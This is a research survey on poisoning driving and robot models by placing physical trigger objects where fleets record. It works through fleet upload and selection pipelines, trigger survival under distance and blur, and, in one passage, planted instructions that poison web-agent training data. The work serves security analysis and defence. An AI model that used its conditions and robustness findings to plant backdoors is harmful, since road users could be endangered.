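# Poisoning vehicle and robot training data by placing trigger objects where fleets record

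## What the attack is and what it would need

Companies that build driver-assistance systems, driverless cars and mobile robots train their models partly on recordings from their fleets, the vehicles and robots already in use. These fleets move through streets, car parks, warehouses and homes, where strangers determine much of what the cameras record. An attacker might use this influence to plant a hidden fault in a model that the developer has not trained yet.

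Suppose someone puts the same small sticker on the stop signs of one district where fleet cars pass every day. The cars record the signs, and the developer receives some of the recordings and trains its next model on them. The attacker hopes that this model will mistake any stop sign with that sticker for a speed limit sign, so that a car fails to stop at a junction of the attacker's choosing. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on defences, gives almost the same example, in which the attacker has no access to the developer's systems. Such an attack may never have happened. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), a review of how to test self-driving cars, reports no known poisoning attack on such vehicles in the media or in earlier research.

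### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

The sticker plan is a form of data poisoning, the term the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses for attacks that add or change examples in a training set. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which a developer's ordinary accuracy checks will usually show. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, a narrower behaviour that stays hidden on normal inputs and appears when a chosen cue, the backdoor trigger, is present.

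The stop sign with a sticker comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which NIST credits with the first backdoor poisoning attack. The researchers tried it with a yellow Post-it note. Their attacker wants a model that scores well enough on the buyer's own test images for the buyer to accept it, but gives a different answer from an honestly trained model whenever the trigger is there. In the terms used in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), "stop sign" is the source class, "speed limit" is the target class and the sticker is the backdoor trigger.

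Much of the research uses triggers that exist only in the image file, such as a block of pixels in one corner. A physical trigger is a real object, sticker, pattern or light in the scene. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, distinguish the two by whether the trigger is present when the camera takes the picture.

A training example usually pairs an image with a label that gives the right answer. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker gives images containing the trigger a wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign with a sticker on it. In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct and the harm comes from what the images contain. NIST considers the clean-label attacker more realistic, since someone else often does the labelling, but adds that these attacks typically need more poisoned samples.

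The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, so 500 altered images in a set of 100,000 make 0.5%. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker chose. It means little without the accuracy on clean inputs, because a backdoor that spoils normal performance is easy to notice. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, used the BadNets method to poison 0.3% of a standard set of small photographs. Their model got 94.7% of clean images right, the same as an unpoisoned one, and the attack success rate was 100%. Across four datasets at that poisoning rate, BadNets had a success rate of at least 86%, while a clean-label attack called Narcissus ranged from 14% to 99%. However, the researchers inserted these triggers digitally, directly into the data.

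### How poisoned examples change a model

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A loss function measures the mismatch for each example. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the objective of a poisoned training run as a sum of two losses, in essence:

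minimise over θ:  Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)  +  Σⱼ₌₁ᵐ ℓ(θ, x′ⱼ, yₜ)

θ denotes the model's parameters and ℓ the loss on one example. The first sum, the clean loss, runs over the n normal images xᵢ with their correct labels yᵢ. It is small when the model gets ordinary scenes right. The second sum, the attack loss, runs over the m images x′ⱼ that contain the trigger, each paired with the attacker's target label yₜ. It is small when the model gives that label to anything with the trigger. The poisoning rate is m/(n + m).

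The formula doesn't mark any example as poisoned. The training software works through one list of n + m examples, and a network makes both sums small by behaving normally unless the trigger is present, in which case the trigger overrides everything else. Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side, one that recognises signs and one that only checks for the sticker, with a last step in which the sticker check overrides the sign recogniser. An attacker cannot add a second network to the developer's design, so training has to build the sticker check into the weights of the existing network.

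The second sum depends mainly on the target label yₜ, which is a problem for the sticker plan. If whoever labels the recordings marks a stickered stop sign as a stop sign, the second sum trains the model to read stickered stop signs correctly and, if anything, makes the next model slightly harder to fool with stickers. Labels matter in the same way in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, where Wenger and colleagues looked for ready-made triggers in public photo collections. These collections contain many objects that appear together, such as a pencil on a table, but to make the pencil a backdoor trigger, someone still has to relabel the tables with pencils as, say, chairs.

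Some driving and robot models learn from recorded behaviour instead of object labels. For these models, y is the steering, braking or arm movement recorded with the image, so the attacker needs an object that appears in images paired with the wrong movement.

### Backdoors and evasion attacks

Stickers on stop signs also feature in better-known research on evasion attacks, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and crafts an input that fools a finished model. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work of this type, in which researchers designed sticker patterns that made an honestly trained network misread a stop sign. Such a pattern has to exploit weaknesses the network already has. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose any trigger, which could make it less noticeable. Wenger and colleagues, for example, used plain objects such as a scarf or a pair of sunglasses to trigger backdoors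 in face recognition. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, distinguishes the two attacks by their reach, since a backdoor trigger is meant to work on any input and in any model trained on the poisoned data.

According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. Someone on the street can easily control the inputs by putting a sticker on another sign, but it is doubtful that they could control the training data.

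The environment-only attacker in the sticker case acts before the model is trained. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar phrase, "environment-only access", for attackers who rearrange the objects around a robot just before it acts, for example so that the object it will pick up is supporting something heavy. Across five robot control models, this raised the rate of hazardous actions to 83.4% on average. The attack did not change the models, so the result shows weaknesses in finished models but doesn't show whether surroundings can corrupt training.

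### What the attacker can touch

Published attacks differ most in how much access the attacker has, and their success rates are hard to interpret without that information. Gu and colleagues assume that the victim outsources training or downloads a ready-made model. This gives the attacker nearly full control, including the ability to add samples, change labels, alter the learning settings or set the weights by hand. Three more limited levels of access matter for fleets.

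An attacker with write access to the dataset can insert or alter training recordings. In *Mirage* (2026), which targets detectors that use LiDAR (laser range sensing), the attacker adds a limited number of poisoned samples to the training set and leaves the annotations correct. In *LaserGuider* (2024), the attacker tampers with a dataset and puts it online for developers to download. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026), the attacker supplies recordings from remotely operated robots and can change the video frames but cannot add unsafe action sequences.

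An attacker who controls the labels can choose what the model learns to do when it sees the trigger. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues assumed this control in their face experiments. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) assumed it for one of the two attacks in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*. In that attack, the attacker draws the lane boundary in the wrong direction. They argue that the threat is plausible because driving developers commonly hire outside firms to annotate their data, and a dishonest firm could easily mislabel it.

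The environment-only attacker can change what the cameras record but cannot touch the dataset, the labels or the training. In their survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) distinguish physical access, which lets someone manipulate objects around a vehicle, from the privileged access needed to change stored data. They too mention a stop sign with a sticker as a poisoning example, but they class it as dirty-label, which means something other than the sticker must supply the wrong label.

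Most published physical backdoor experiments assume that the attacker can write to the training data or control its labels. This assumption is easy to miss because "physical" often describes only the moment of attack. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the attacker inserts traffic cones into existing images for training and later puts real cones on the road. In *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), the attacker prints a trigger and fixes it to a parked car or the road surface, where it activates a backdoor already in the model. Neither experiment tests whether cones or printouts left by a road could have got into the training data unaided. One exception is the simulated billboard experiment in *Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020), where the attacker changes only the surroundings and an honest person labels the data.

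Research on AI agents that browse the web offers a partial parallel. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) treats poisoning the environment where data is collected as a separate threat model, and reports results similar to those of direct data poisoning. In that setting, a "teacher" agent gathers the training examples, and an instruction planted in its environment gets it to carry out the attacker's action. The next model then learns to copy the recorded action. The planted text therefore supplies both the input and the wrong answer, whereas a sticker on a stop sign supplies only the input unless it also misleads the person or system labelling the data.

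### The chain of conditions

For the environment-only attacker to succeed, all of the following have to hold. The sections that follow take them in turn.

1. A fleet camera records the object.
2. The vehicle's upload rule, the test by which it decides which recordings to send back, selects that recording, and the developer keeps it for training.
3. The object is still visible after distance, blur, compression and resizing have done their work on the image.
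4. The recording gets a label, or a recorded driving action, that helps the attacker.
5. Enough such recordings reach the training set for the model to learn the connection.
6. Nobody notices, whether on the street, in the labelling team or in the developer's checks on the data and the finished model.
7. The attacker can reproduce the object later in a form to which the model still responds.

The last condition is harder to meet than it looks. *DETOUR* (2026), on object detectors, reports that effectiveness can drop sharply as the trigger appears further from its position in the training images, and someone placing a sign on a pavement can't control where it will appear in the frame.

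Several of the conditions also conflict. A larger sticker survives image processing better but is easier to notice. Putting stickers on more signs produces more recordings, but also more chances for a road crew or a labeller to question them. An everyday object attracts no suspicion, but ordinary people may set off the backdoor by accident and report it, a concern that *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) raises about face recognition. Han and colleagues tried a compromise, using a pair of cones, one upright and one fallen, in a fixed position near the lane boundary. Cones look normal on a road, and the team could not find that arrangement in common traffic datasets. But because the trigger is rare, the attacker has to supply every example of it.

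In laboratory studies, researchers set the poisoning rate and then measure the attack success rate. An environment-only attacker cannot set the poisoning rate, because it depends on what the fleet's cameras record, which recordings are uploaded and how they are labelled. The attacker also has no direct way to find out what the rate was.

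## How fleets choose which recordings become training data

A car with eight cameras produces more video than its maker can afford to keep, so most cars that pass a stop sign with a trigger sticker on it will probably send back no video of it. The recordings that cars do send go through several rounds of selection before anyone trains a model on them.

The car records the scene with its cameras, checks the recording against an upload rule and, if it passes, sends it to servers over Wi-Fi or a mobile network. Engineers then search the stored recordings for scenes that the model handles badly, remove near-duplicates, cut back the most common scenes and queue the rest for labelling. Developers call this cycle a data engine or data flywheel, and *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists versions of it at Tesla, Scale AI, Aurora and Momenta.

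### What leaves the car

By default, a Tesla processes its camera images on board and sends none of them to the company. Owners have to consent before the car shares recordings for what Tesla calls "fleet learning" in its *Customer Privacy Notice*. Even then, according to Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* (undated), the cars collect clips only in limited scenarios, and each clip is perhaps several megabytes.

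Tesla's driverless taxis can send two kinds of recording, which the *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* lists as safety events and fleet learning. A collision or similar event produces a clip of up to 30 seconds. Fleet learning covers ordinary things such as lane lines and street signs, so a sticker on a sign would most likely be collected this way. Tesla also runs validation cars, which record their surroundings and send the files to its servers, according to the *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice*. If these cars upload everything they record, a placed object would easily be collected, but only on the roads where they drive.

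In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), described "500 years of driving", more than the company could ever store. A random sample would be mostly dull motorway driving, he said. His team narrows the data to the essential part by writing explicit rules, sending out small networks that look for particular scenarios, and comparing the model's predictions with what then happened.

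These methods match the types of upload rule that *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) describes across the industry. The simplest rules apply a threshold to a raw signal, as a crash recorder does. Semantic rules select images by recognisable content, such as a particular object or a match with a written description. Error-based rules select moments when behaviour differs from what was expected. In "shadow mode", for example, a model runs without controlling the car, and the software saves the moments when the driver's actions differ from the model's output.

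All of these rules judge each recording on its own, without accounting for whether the developer already has a thousand pictures of the same sign. Other rules score a recording against the existing dataset, but Reis and colleagues point out that many of them rely on a model that was trained on old data and stays the same until the next retraining. This delay would probably help someone who plants an object, because if the first recording of it passes a rule, later ones can keep passing too.

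The rules for selecting recordings change often. In 2021 the newsletter Dynamically Typed reported 221 hand-written rules in its coverage of a talk about Tesla's software. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) presents a system in which a language model turns an engineer's request into a logical condition, and software in the vehicle checks new data against that condition as it comes in.

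### Tesla's patent and the hidden stop signs

*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025) describes an upload rule in much more detail. Tesla applied for this European patent in 2019 and received it in May 2025. The patent centers on a small "trigger classifier", which is unrelated to backdoor triggers.

Suppose the driving network has difficulty with tunnel exits. Engineers gather perhaps a hundred or a thousand images, some with tunnel exits and some without. They run these through a copy of the network that is already in the cars and take the output of an intermediate layer, for example the second to last. This output is a list of numbers that contains more information about the scene than the network's final answer does. The engineers then train the small classifier on these lists. It can be as simple as a weighted sum:

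score(x) = w · h(x) + b

Here h(x) is the layer's output for image x, w is a list of weights of the same length (1,024 in one of Karpathy's examples) and b is a constant. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a score above a threshold such as 0.5 means the image probably shows a tunnel exit. Scoring an image takes very little extra computation, because the car already computes h(x) to drive. Engineers can send a new classifier to the fleet without changing the driving software, and Karpathy expects that pictures of, say, cobblestone roads could start arriving within minutes.

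In addition to requiring a high score, the rule can set conditions on the location, the time of day, the type of road or whether the driver has just switched off the automated driving. To reduce duplicates, it can accept at most one recording every 30 minutes, or only the highest-scoring one from the same place in the last ten minutes. As Karpathy describes them, these checks run inside each car, so they apparently wouldn't stop twenty cars from each sending a recording of the same sign.

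Under one option in the patent, a planted object that set off the classifier a few times might end up in many more recordings. The server can count how many cars have sent images from one area under the same classifier. Once the count reaches a set number (the examples are 1, 3, 10 and 20), the server can tell other cars nearby to run that classifier too, or to send images even if their own scores are below the threshold. The purpose is to record an object, such as an obstruction on a slip road, from angles that the classifier would miss.

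After the upload, a person or a more accurate model may check the images and discard any that don't show tunnel exits. That would remove images uploaded only because the classifier mistook an object for a tunnel exit.

A patent covers options a company may never use, so none of this proves what Tesla's cars do today. Tesla has used the basic method, though. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, an article about a talk Karpathy gave in February 2020, the company's software had trouble with stop signs partly hidden by leaves. Engineers could see the problem because the boxes the software drew around these signs flickered. They trained a detector for hidden signs on images they already had, then sent it to the fleet to collect similar images. The fleet returned tens of thousands of new examples, which the engineers used to make the model more accurate.

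This case closely resembles the sticker plan, because a sticker also covers part of a stop sign. A detector for signs behind leaves might give a stickered sign a high score, or it might not respond to something so small. That detector would also have to be running while the sticker was in place. In the patent, a car may hold 50 to 100 classifiers but run only 20 to 40 at a time, and someone at the roadside cannot see which ones are running.

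### How GM and Mobileye search their archives

Much of Tesla's selection happens in the car, while GM describes a search that happens later. *Scaling world understanding for autonomous systems without equivalent cost scaling* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) says that GM had hundreds of its own test vehicles, rather than customers' cars, and that they had recorded millions of miles. The paper doesn't say how much data they uploaded.

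When recordings arrive, GM's software looks for events such as near misses, ambulances and hard braking. A second system searches the archive in three stages. First, a detection model draws boxes around objects in all the recordings, and an image encoder turns each cropped object into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for objects that look alike. GM can produce tens of millions of embeddings a day for less than a dollar per million. Second, an engineer types a description, and the system finds the embeddings closest to it. Finally, a large vision-language model examines the scene in detail for only the best matches.

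With such an archive, an engineer searching for a new kind of debris or roadworks equipment may find a recording months after it was made, even if nobody wanted it then. A planted object would not have to match any search that was running when the car passed it, but someone at GM would eventually have to search for something like it.

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to many carmakers, works on a much larger scale. Its *Diagnosing the long tail* (May 2026) reports that its systems are installed in over 230 million vehicles worldwide, and that more than 8 million vehicles upload data daily. The company does not say what these uploads contain. Many may be compact map data rather than video, so the figure does not necessarily mean 8 million clips a day.

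Its search tool, Meteor, covers millions of hours of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, explain that a vision-language model writes about 120 words on each clip and scores it for things like visibility and rarity, so that an engineer can ask for night scenes with a rarity above 6. Meteor itself starts from the current model's mistakes. It guesses at a cause, such as "the model misses pedestrians whose legs are hidden", searches for more scenes of that type and measures how the model does on them. In the notation used earlier, it looks for

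max over s of the average of ℓ(θ, x, y) over (x, y) in G(s)

where s is a type of scene that Meteor can describe in words and G(s) is a collection of its variations. If the average loss on G(s) is clearly worse than usual, Meteor passes examples to the training process. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use an average because a search for the single worst image would keep returning freak events and wrongly labelled pictures, and one bad label could derail the training.

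On this account, Meteor would probably discard recordings of an odd object at a single junction as a freak event. If the same object appeared at many junctions and the current model kept getting it wrong, Meteor might treat it as a type of scene.

### Duplicates and common scenes

After the search, developers usually have too many recordings of the same few things. *HelloWorld* (2026) reports unusually detailed figures for a real fleet, although its data trains a model that generates driving video, not one that recognises signs. In June 2026 the team had 1,915,569 clips of 40 seconds each. It removed 53,441 for glare or fog on the lens, and kept 497,773 (26.7%) of the rest.

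The team kept every clip with any of 114 rare tags, including construction, animals and hard braking, or any of 14 further tags for safety-relevant situations, such as unprotected left turns. It trimmed the common scenes, starting with the least unusual clips and spreading the cuts across cities, vehicles and days so that repetitive clips from the same drive went first. *ZYT-World* (2026) follows the same principle with another production fleet, keeping rare weather and manoeuvres and removing some of the ordinary cruising.

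Under rules like these, whether a clip of a planted object is kept depends mainly on the rest of the scene. If a stickered stop sign appears in a clip with a rare tag, the clip stays. Because the dataset shrinks to about a quarter of its size, the share of such clips rises by a factor of 3.74, and the poisoning rate from them would rise with it. A clip of the same sign on an ordinary street in daylight is much less likely to be kept. The rules removed 72% of the clips with common tags, and they would remove a clip with nothing unusual in it even more often, since many of the common-tag clips that were kept also have a rare tag. The effects on stickered signs are inferred from the published rules, because the team did not study planted objects.

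Removing near-duplicates also limits how many repeated views reach the training set. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes sorting video clips into 10,000 clusters by their embeddings and comparing the clips within each cluster, which removed about 30% of the training data. *BLUE* (2026), on a driving model that uses language, describes thinning out frames recorded while a car is standing still. From a run of L almost identical frames, it keeps the square root of L, rounded up, with a minimum of two. A car that waits beside a stickered sign for 100 frames would therefore contribute ten. An attacker who counts camera frames will greatly overestimate how many reach the training set. Recordings from separate visits in different light and traffic are more likely to be kept.

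### How robot makers gather recordings

Most robot makers have far fewer machines among the public than carmakers have cars, so they rely more on recordings they arrange themselves. Some use teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely and the system stores the camera images together with the movements. Others have staff wear cameras while doing a job by hand. Robots already at work can send recordings back much as cars do, and laboratories and hobbyists upload datasets for others to use.

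Tesla does some of this for its humanoid robot, Optimus. For a recruitment event between July and September 2025, Tesla advertised jobs labelling data from its cars and from "Optimus Data Collectors", who are presumably people hired to record demonstrations. If these workers record on company premises, strangers have little influence over what they see. A robot in a shop or on a pavement is much more exposed. Whoever uploads a community dataset chooses both the images and the movements, so that person has write access and is not an environment-only attacker.

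Robot recordings are also very repetitive. *OSCAR* (2026), which combines robot data with first-person human video, reports that both often show similar tasks in the same place. The team removes clips that look alike unless their movements clearly differ. A poster on a workshop wall could therefore stay in the dataset alongside many different movements, and the model would be unlikely to associate it with any one of them.

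### Do searches for unusual scenes favour a planted object?

Developers do select recordings because they are unusual. *AXE* (2026), an entry in a simulated driving competition, added 1,400 clips to its training data, chosen partly by how much they differed from the existing data and how closely they resembled scenes where its model had failed. The experimental evidence is mixed on whether such a search would pick out a strange sticker, and none of it comes from real objects placed in front of a fleet.

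The most direct test concerns active learning, in which the current model helps to choose which images people should label next. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(x) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to answer k. H is low when the model is sure of one answer and high when it spreads its probability over several. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, added correctly labelled poisoned images to a pool of small photographs, at 0.5% of the pool, and let different selection methods choose a tenth of the pool for labelling. Random selection took 7.6% of the poisoned images and entropy-based selection took 29.1%. After the researchers had adjusted the images to make the model less certain, it took 89.4%. The attack success rate was 14.6% with random selection, 29.7% with entropy and 43.7% with entropy and adjusted images.

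In these experiments, the attacker could read the model's parameters and edit the image files. The 29.1% result also depended on access to the model, because the researchers had started from images that already confused it. With a different trigger and pictures of clothing, entropy-based selection took only 2.0% of the unadjusted poisoned images, compared with 12.8% for random selection. When Zhi and colleagues used attacks prepared on one model against another, the advantage over random selection disappeared. A roadside attacker is closest to this last case, since they would not normally have the developer's current model.

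Selection can also work against a backdoor. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) reports that choosing the most informative examples during training puts more weight on the normal task and partly weakens a backdoor, although some poisoned images are still selected. This is probably because a model learns a simple trigger quickly and is then no longer uncertain about it. If so, a fleet might favor recordings of a sticker when it first appears, then stop favoring them once a model has trained on it.

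A search for failures would also make the attack harder. If the current model reads a stickered stop sign correctly, the search would generally not select it. A sticker that makes the model misread the sign is more likely to reach the training set, but it would be there as an example of a mistake the developer wants to correct, and the people or models labeling it may well check the sign more carefully than usual.

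## Whether a trigger object survives distance, motion and image processing

A recording that passes every round of selection is still useless to the attacker if the sticker in it has shrunk to a few blurred pixels. During training, the model receives each image as a grid of numbers, called a tensor, which is often much smaller than the camera's original image. The sticker has to be recognisable in that grid and again, months later, in the live images of a car running the finished model.

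### How many pixels an object covers

The pinhole formula gives the width of an object in an image:

pixels = f × w / d

Here w is the object's width, d is its distance from the camera and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. For a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, f is 960 / tan 30°, or about 1,663. A 10 cm sticker therefore covers about 17 pixels at 10 m and 5.5 pixels at 30 m. Developers often shrink images before training to reduce computation, and halving the resolution halves these widths.

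| Object | 10 m | 30 m | 60 m | 30 m, half resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker, 10 cm | 17 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Stop sign, 75 cm | 125 | 42 | 21 | 21 |
| Billboard, 3 m | 499 | 166 | 83 | 83 |

The number of pixels inside the sticker falls even faster, with the square of the distance. A square sticker fills about 280 pixels at 10 m but only 8 at 30 m after the resolution is halved, which is hardly enough to show a colour, let alone a pattern.

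If a model needs the sticker to be at least 10 pixels wide, the car has to be within 17 m at full resolution. If the sign stands 3 m to the side of the camera's path, it leaves the picture at about 5 m. At 50 km/h, the camera would record a large enough sticker for 0.8 seconds, or about 25 frames at 30 frames a second. At half resolution this falls to 0.2 seconds and about seven frames, and the developer may keep none of them. The billboard would stay above 10 pixels out to almost 500 m if nothing blocked the view, but a new billboard is much harder to put up unnoticed than a sticker.

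The 10-pixel limit is only an illustration, because networks can learn smaller triggers if they always look the same. Some systems also crop and enlarge the sign before classifying it. The sticker then takes up the same share of the cropped image at any distance, about 13% of the width for a 75 cm sign. Its position also becomes more regular, but enlarging the crop cannot restore detail the camera never recorded.

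### Motion, light and image processing

A flat sticker also looks narrower from the side, with half its full width visible at 60 degrees from head-on. Motion blur is worst at close range, where the sticker would otherwise be easiest to see. For the sign 3 m to the side, a 10-millisecond exposure at 50 km/h smears the image by about 7 pixels at 10 m, but by less than one pixel at 30 m. Exposures are usually much shorter in bright daylight, so blur is mainly a problem at dusk and at night.

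Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, measured several of these effects on a detector with a backdoor that made it stop reporting people. The trigger was a picture of a face. The attack success rate was 79% with mild simulated motion blur and 21% with much stronger blur. Adding more raindrops reduced success only from 74% to 69%, probably because the drops rarely covered the whole trigger. Changes in light, which the researchers imitated by altering the colour saturation, had a larger effect. Success fell to 55% when they cut saturation by a fifth and to 16% when they raised it by a fifth, though the higher saturation also made the detector worse at ordinary detection.

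Real light varies in more ways than saturation. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a model then classified as 80 km/h. Many cameras also have a rolling shutter, which exposes the picture row by row, so a lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice can leave stripes across a sign in the image. Both effects have been used in evasion attacks on finished models, but ordinary glare and flicker could distort a trigger in much the same way. *FIGhost* (2025) makes light part of the trigger by using fluorescent ink on traffic signs.

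JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores the fine detail in each block only roughly. At 30 m the 10 cm sticker could fit inside one block. Its average colour would probably survive, but a printed pattern might not. Wenger and colleagues tried blur, compression and noise on face triggers. They found that the trigger's position on the face was critical, because the models relied more on the centre of the face than on its edge.

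Developers also randomly flip, crop, brighten or otherwise change training images so that the model works better on new scenes. This practice, called augmentation, can cut a trigger out of some examples, but it can also help the attacker by training the model on many versions of the same trigger.

Distance is also a problem for laser sensors. *MOBA* (2025), a paper on backdoors in LiDAR detectors, explains that an object returns fewer points the farther away it is. The attacker therefore reduces the simulated trigger's point density with distance while keeping its physical size the same.

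### Small changes can switch off a fixed trigger

Many backdoor experiments use a trigger with the same pixels in the same place in every image. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) tested how much such a trigger could change before it stopped working. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs 32 pixels wide, with a black and grey square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of the poisoned images. The attack success rate was 100% with the square in that corner but fell below 50% when they moved it by two or three pixels. Darkening the grey pixels also reduced the rate sharply, while brightening them made little difference. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) had already reported that both position and appearance matter.

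Flipping each test image horizontally reduced the attack's success rate to about 1%. Shrinking the image by four pixels and padding the edges at random reduced it to below 2%, though the first network's accuracy on clean images also fell, from 91.9% to 87.6%. Li and colleagues then applied random flips and shrinking to the poisoned images during training, and the success rate returned to 100% under all of these changes. They also printed some images and photographed them from near and far. The backdoor trained with flips and shrinking worked in every photograph they showed, while the ordinary one failed. This test used only a few prints, in conditions very different from those on a road.

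*DETOUR* reports a similar result for size. Its researchers trained an object detector with a trigger 50 pixels wide in images 640 pixels wide. The attack succeeded 87% of the time at that size, around 70% at 100 pixels, and less than 10% at 10 pixels, the width the trigger would have from five times as far away. The researchers attribute the drop at small sizes to the detector's layers, which shrink the image and can erase a small trigger.

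They then photographed a mug from many sides and inserted it into the training data at different sizes and positions. The average success rate over positions across the whole image rose to 91%, compared with 21% for a fixed trigger. For these results, they controlled the whole training process and poisoned 30% of the data for some attacks and 70% for others.

Qian and colleagues found that matching the trigger's size to its surroundings also helps. When they scaled the face picture to fit each person in the training images, the attack succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 31% to 50% for any single fixed size. In a simulated 3D world, an ordinary backdoor worked in 92% of images at 2 m, 17% at 7 m and 13% at 12 m. After training with scaled triggers and deliberately difficult distortions, the figures at the same distances were 100%, 83% and 79%. At a viewing angle of 60 degrees, even the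 improved attack worked only 29% of the time.

The same team printed the face on a T-shirt and filmed a person wearing it indoors, in sunshine and in rain. Across nine videos, the improved backdoor hid the person in 36% to 78% of cases, and the ordinary backdoor did so in 3% to 22%. Folds in the cloth probably made this test harder than the simulation.

### A real basketball works better than a printed pattern

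Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Detector Collapse*, compared printed triggers with a solid object. Their attack makes a detector report masses of false objects or miss nearly everything. They filmed the triggers at angles from 15 to 165 degrees and distances from 1 to 5 m, with 100 consecutive frames in each of five zones. A printed chessboard worked in 93% of frames from the front, but in only 15% to 17% at the widest angles. None of the four printed patterns worked in the farthest zone.

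For the solid trigger, an image generator added many slightly different basketballs to the training pictures, and the model was then tested with a real ball. Success averaged 76% across the angles and 75% across the distances. The best averages for printed patterns were 52% across the angles and 38% across the distances, the latter from a printed picture of a basketball.

The comparison changes two things at once, since the real ball had both a solid shape and varied training images. A ball also looks almost the same from every side, so it may be easier to recognise at an angle than a chair or a road sign. The distances were also short for traffic. Even the real ball worked in only 41% of frames in the farthest zone, and at 30 m an object would have to be almost 1.5 m wide to look as large as a basketball does at 5 m.

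Printing also adds defects. *BadCLIP++* (2026) lists uneven colour, jagged edges and small size errors in stickers from ordinary printers. It also reports that the BadNets attack became much weaker when the sticker was at an angle or the target was off-centre.

A trigger based on how objects are arranged may be more robust than one based on a single object's appearance. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses a spatial relation between objects as its trigger. The attack's success rate was close to 100% in four videos with different light, angles and distances, and about 5% lower in two videos with more extreme conditions.

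### Mud on the road as a trigger

*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents BadLANE, an attack designed for the constantly changing conditions in which a driving camera sees the road. Its trigger is a scattered patch of brown pixels with no fixed shape, like mud on the road or the lens. The researchers placed it at random positions in the training images and trained a generator to produce versions for sunlight, shadow, rain and snow. Their attacker can edit both the images and the lane labels, and poisons 10% of the training set.

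The backdoor shifts the detected lane lines 60 pixels sideways. The attack success rate here is the share of lane points that the model places within 20 pixels of where the attacker wants them. The comparison included the traffic cones from Han and colleagues' attack, and these are the results for one of the four lane models:

| Condition at test time | Traffic cones | BadLANE |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged scene | 94% | 94% |
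| Different position | 55% | 87% |
| Different viewpoint | 64% | 94% |
| Different size | 93% | 93% |
| Sunlight | 51% | 92% |
| Shadow | 52% | 94% |
| Rain | 79% | 94% |
| Snow | 60% | 92% |

The low scores in this table probably overstate how well the attack worked. On another of the models, the BadNets trigger scored about 53% in every condition, including the unchanged scene, which suggests that a model scores about that much when the backdoor has no effect. If so, sunlight and shadow stopped the cones from activating the backdoor at all. BadLANE's score also varied, falling to 70% on that other model when the patch changed size.

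When the researchers removed the generated weather versions from the attack, its average success under different weather and light fell from 93% to 83% on the first model. When they also replaced the shapeless patch with a fixed brown square, success under changes of position, shape, viewpoint and size fell from 92% to 71%.

The researchers then drove a small robot car along an indoor model road 180 times at 1 km/h. With A4-sized mud stickers on the road, the car left its lane in 90% to 95% of runs, depending on the camera angle and the light. With dirt on the lens instead, it left its lane in 75% to 85% of runs, and with neither trigger, in 5% to 10%. However, an A4 sheet is large on a model road, and there is almost no motion blur at 1 km/h. A trigger this general also has a drawback for the attacker, because real mud is common on roads and could set off the backdoor during the developer's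 own tests.

### Why the trigger has to survive twice

In training, the trigger has to be visible in enough of the processed images. If the sticker has shrunk to nothing in most of them, the model learns nothing about it from those images, and the real poisoning rate is lower than the number of stickered signs filmed would suggest. At activation, the trigger has to work on one particular car, in whatever light and weather it meets. It also has to resemble what the model learned, as DETOUR's test of different sizes shows.

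Training images have usually been compressed and stored, while the model in the car probably gets its frames almost directly from the camera. A trigger could therefore be sharper at activation than it was in training, and this difference might weaken the attack.

In most of the experiments above, the researchers added the trigger to the training images digitally. Wenger and colleagues instead photographed people wearing real objects for the training set. An environment-only attacker would have the same advantage, because the fleet would record the actual sticker, with its printing faults, through the same type of camera that later films it on the road.

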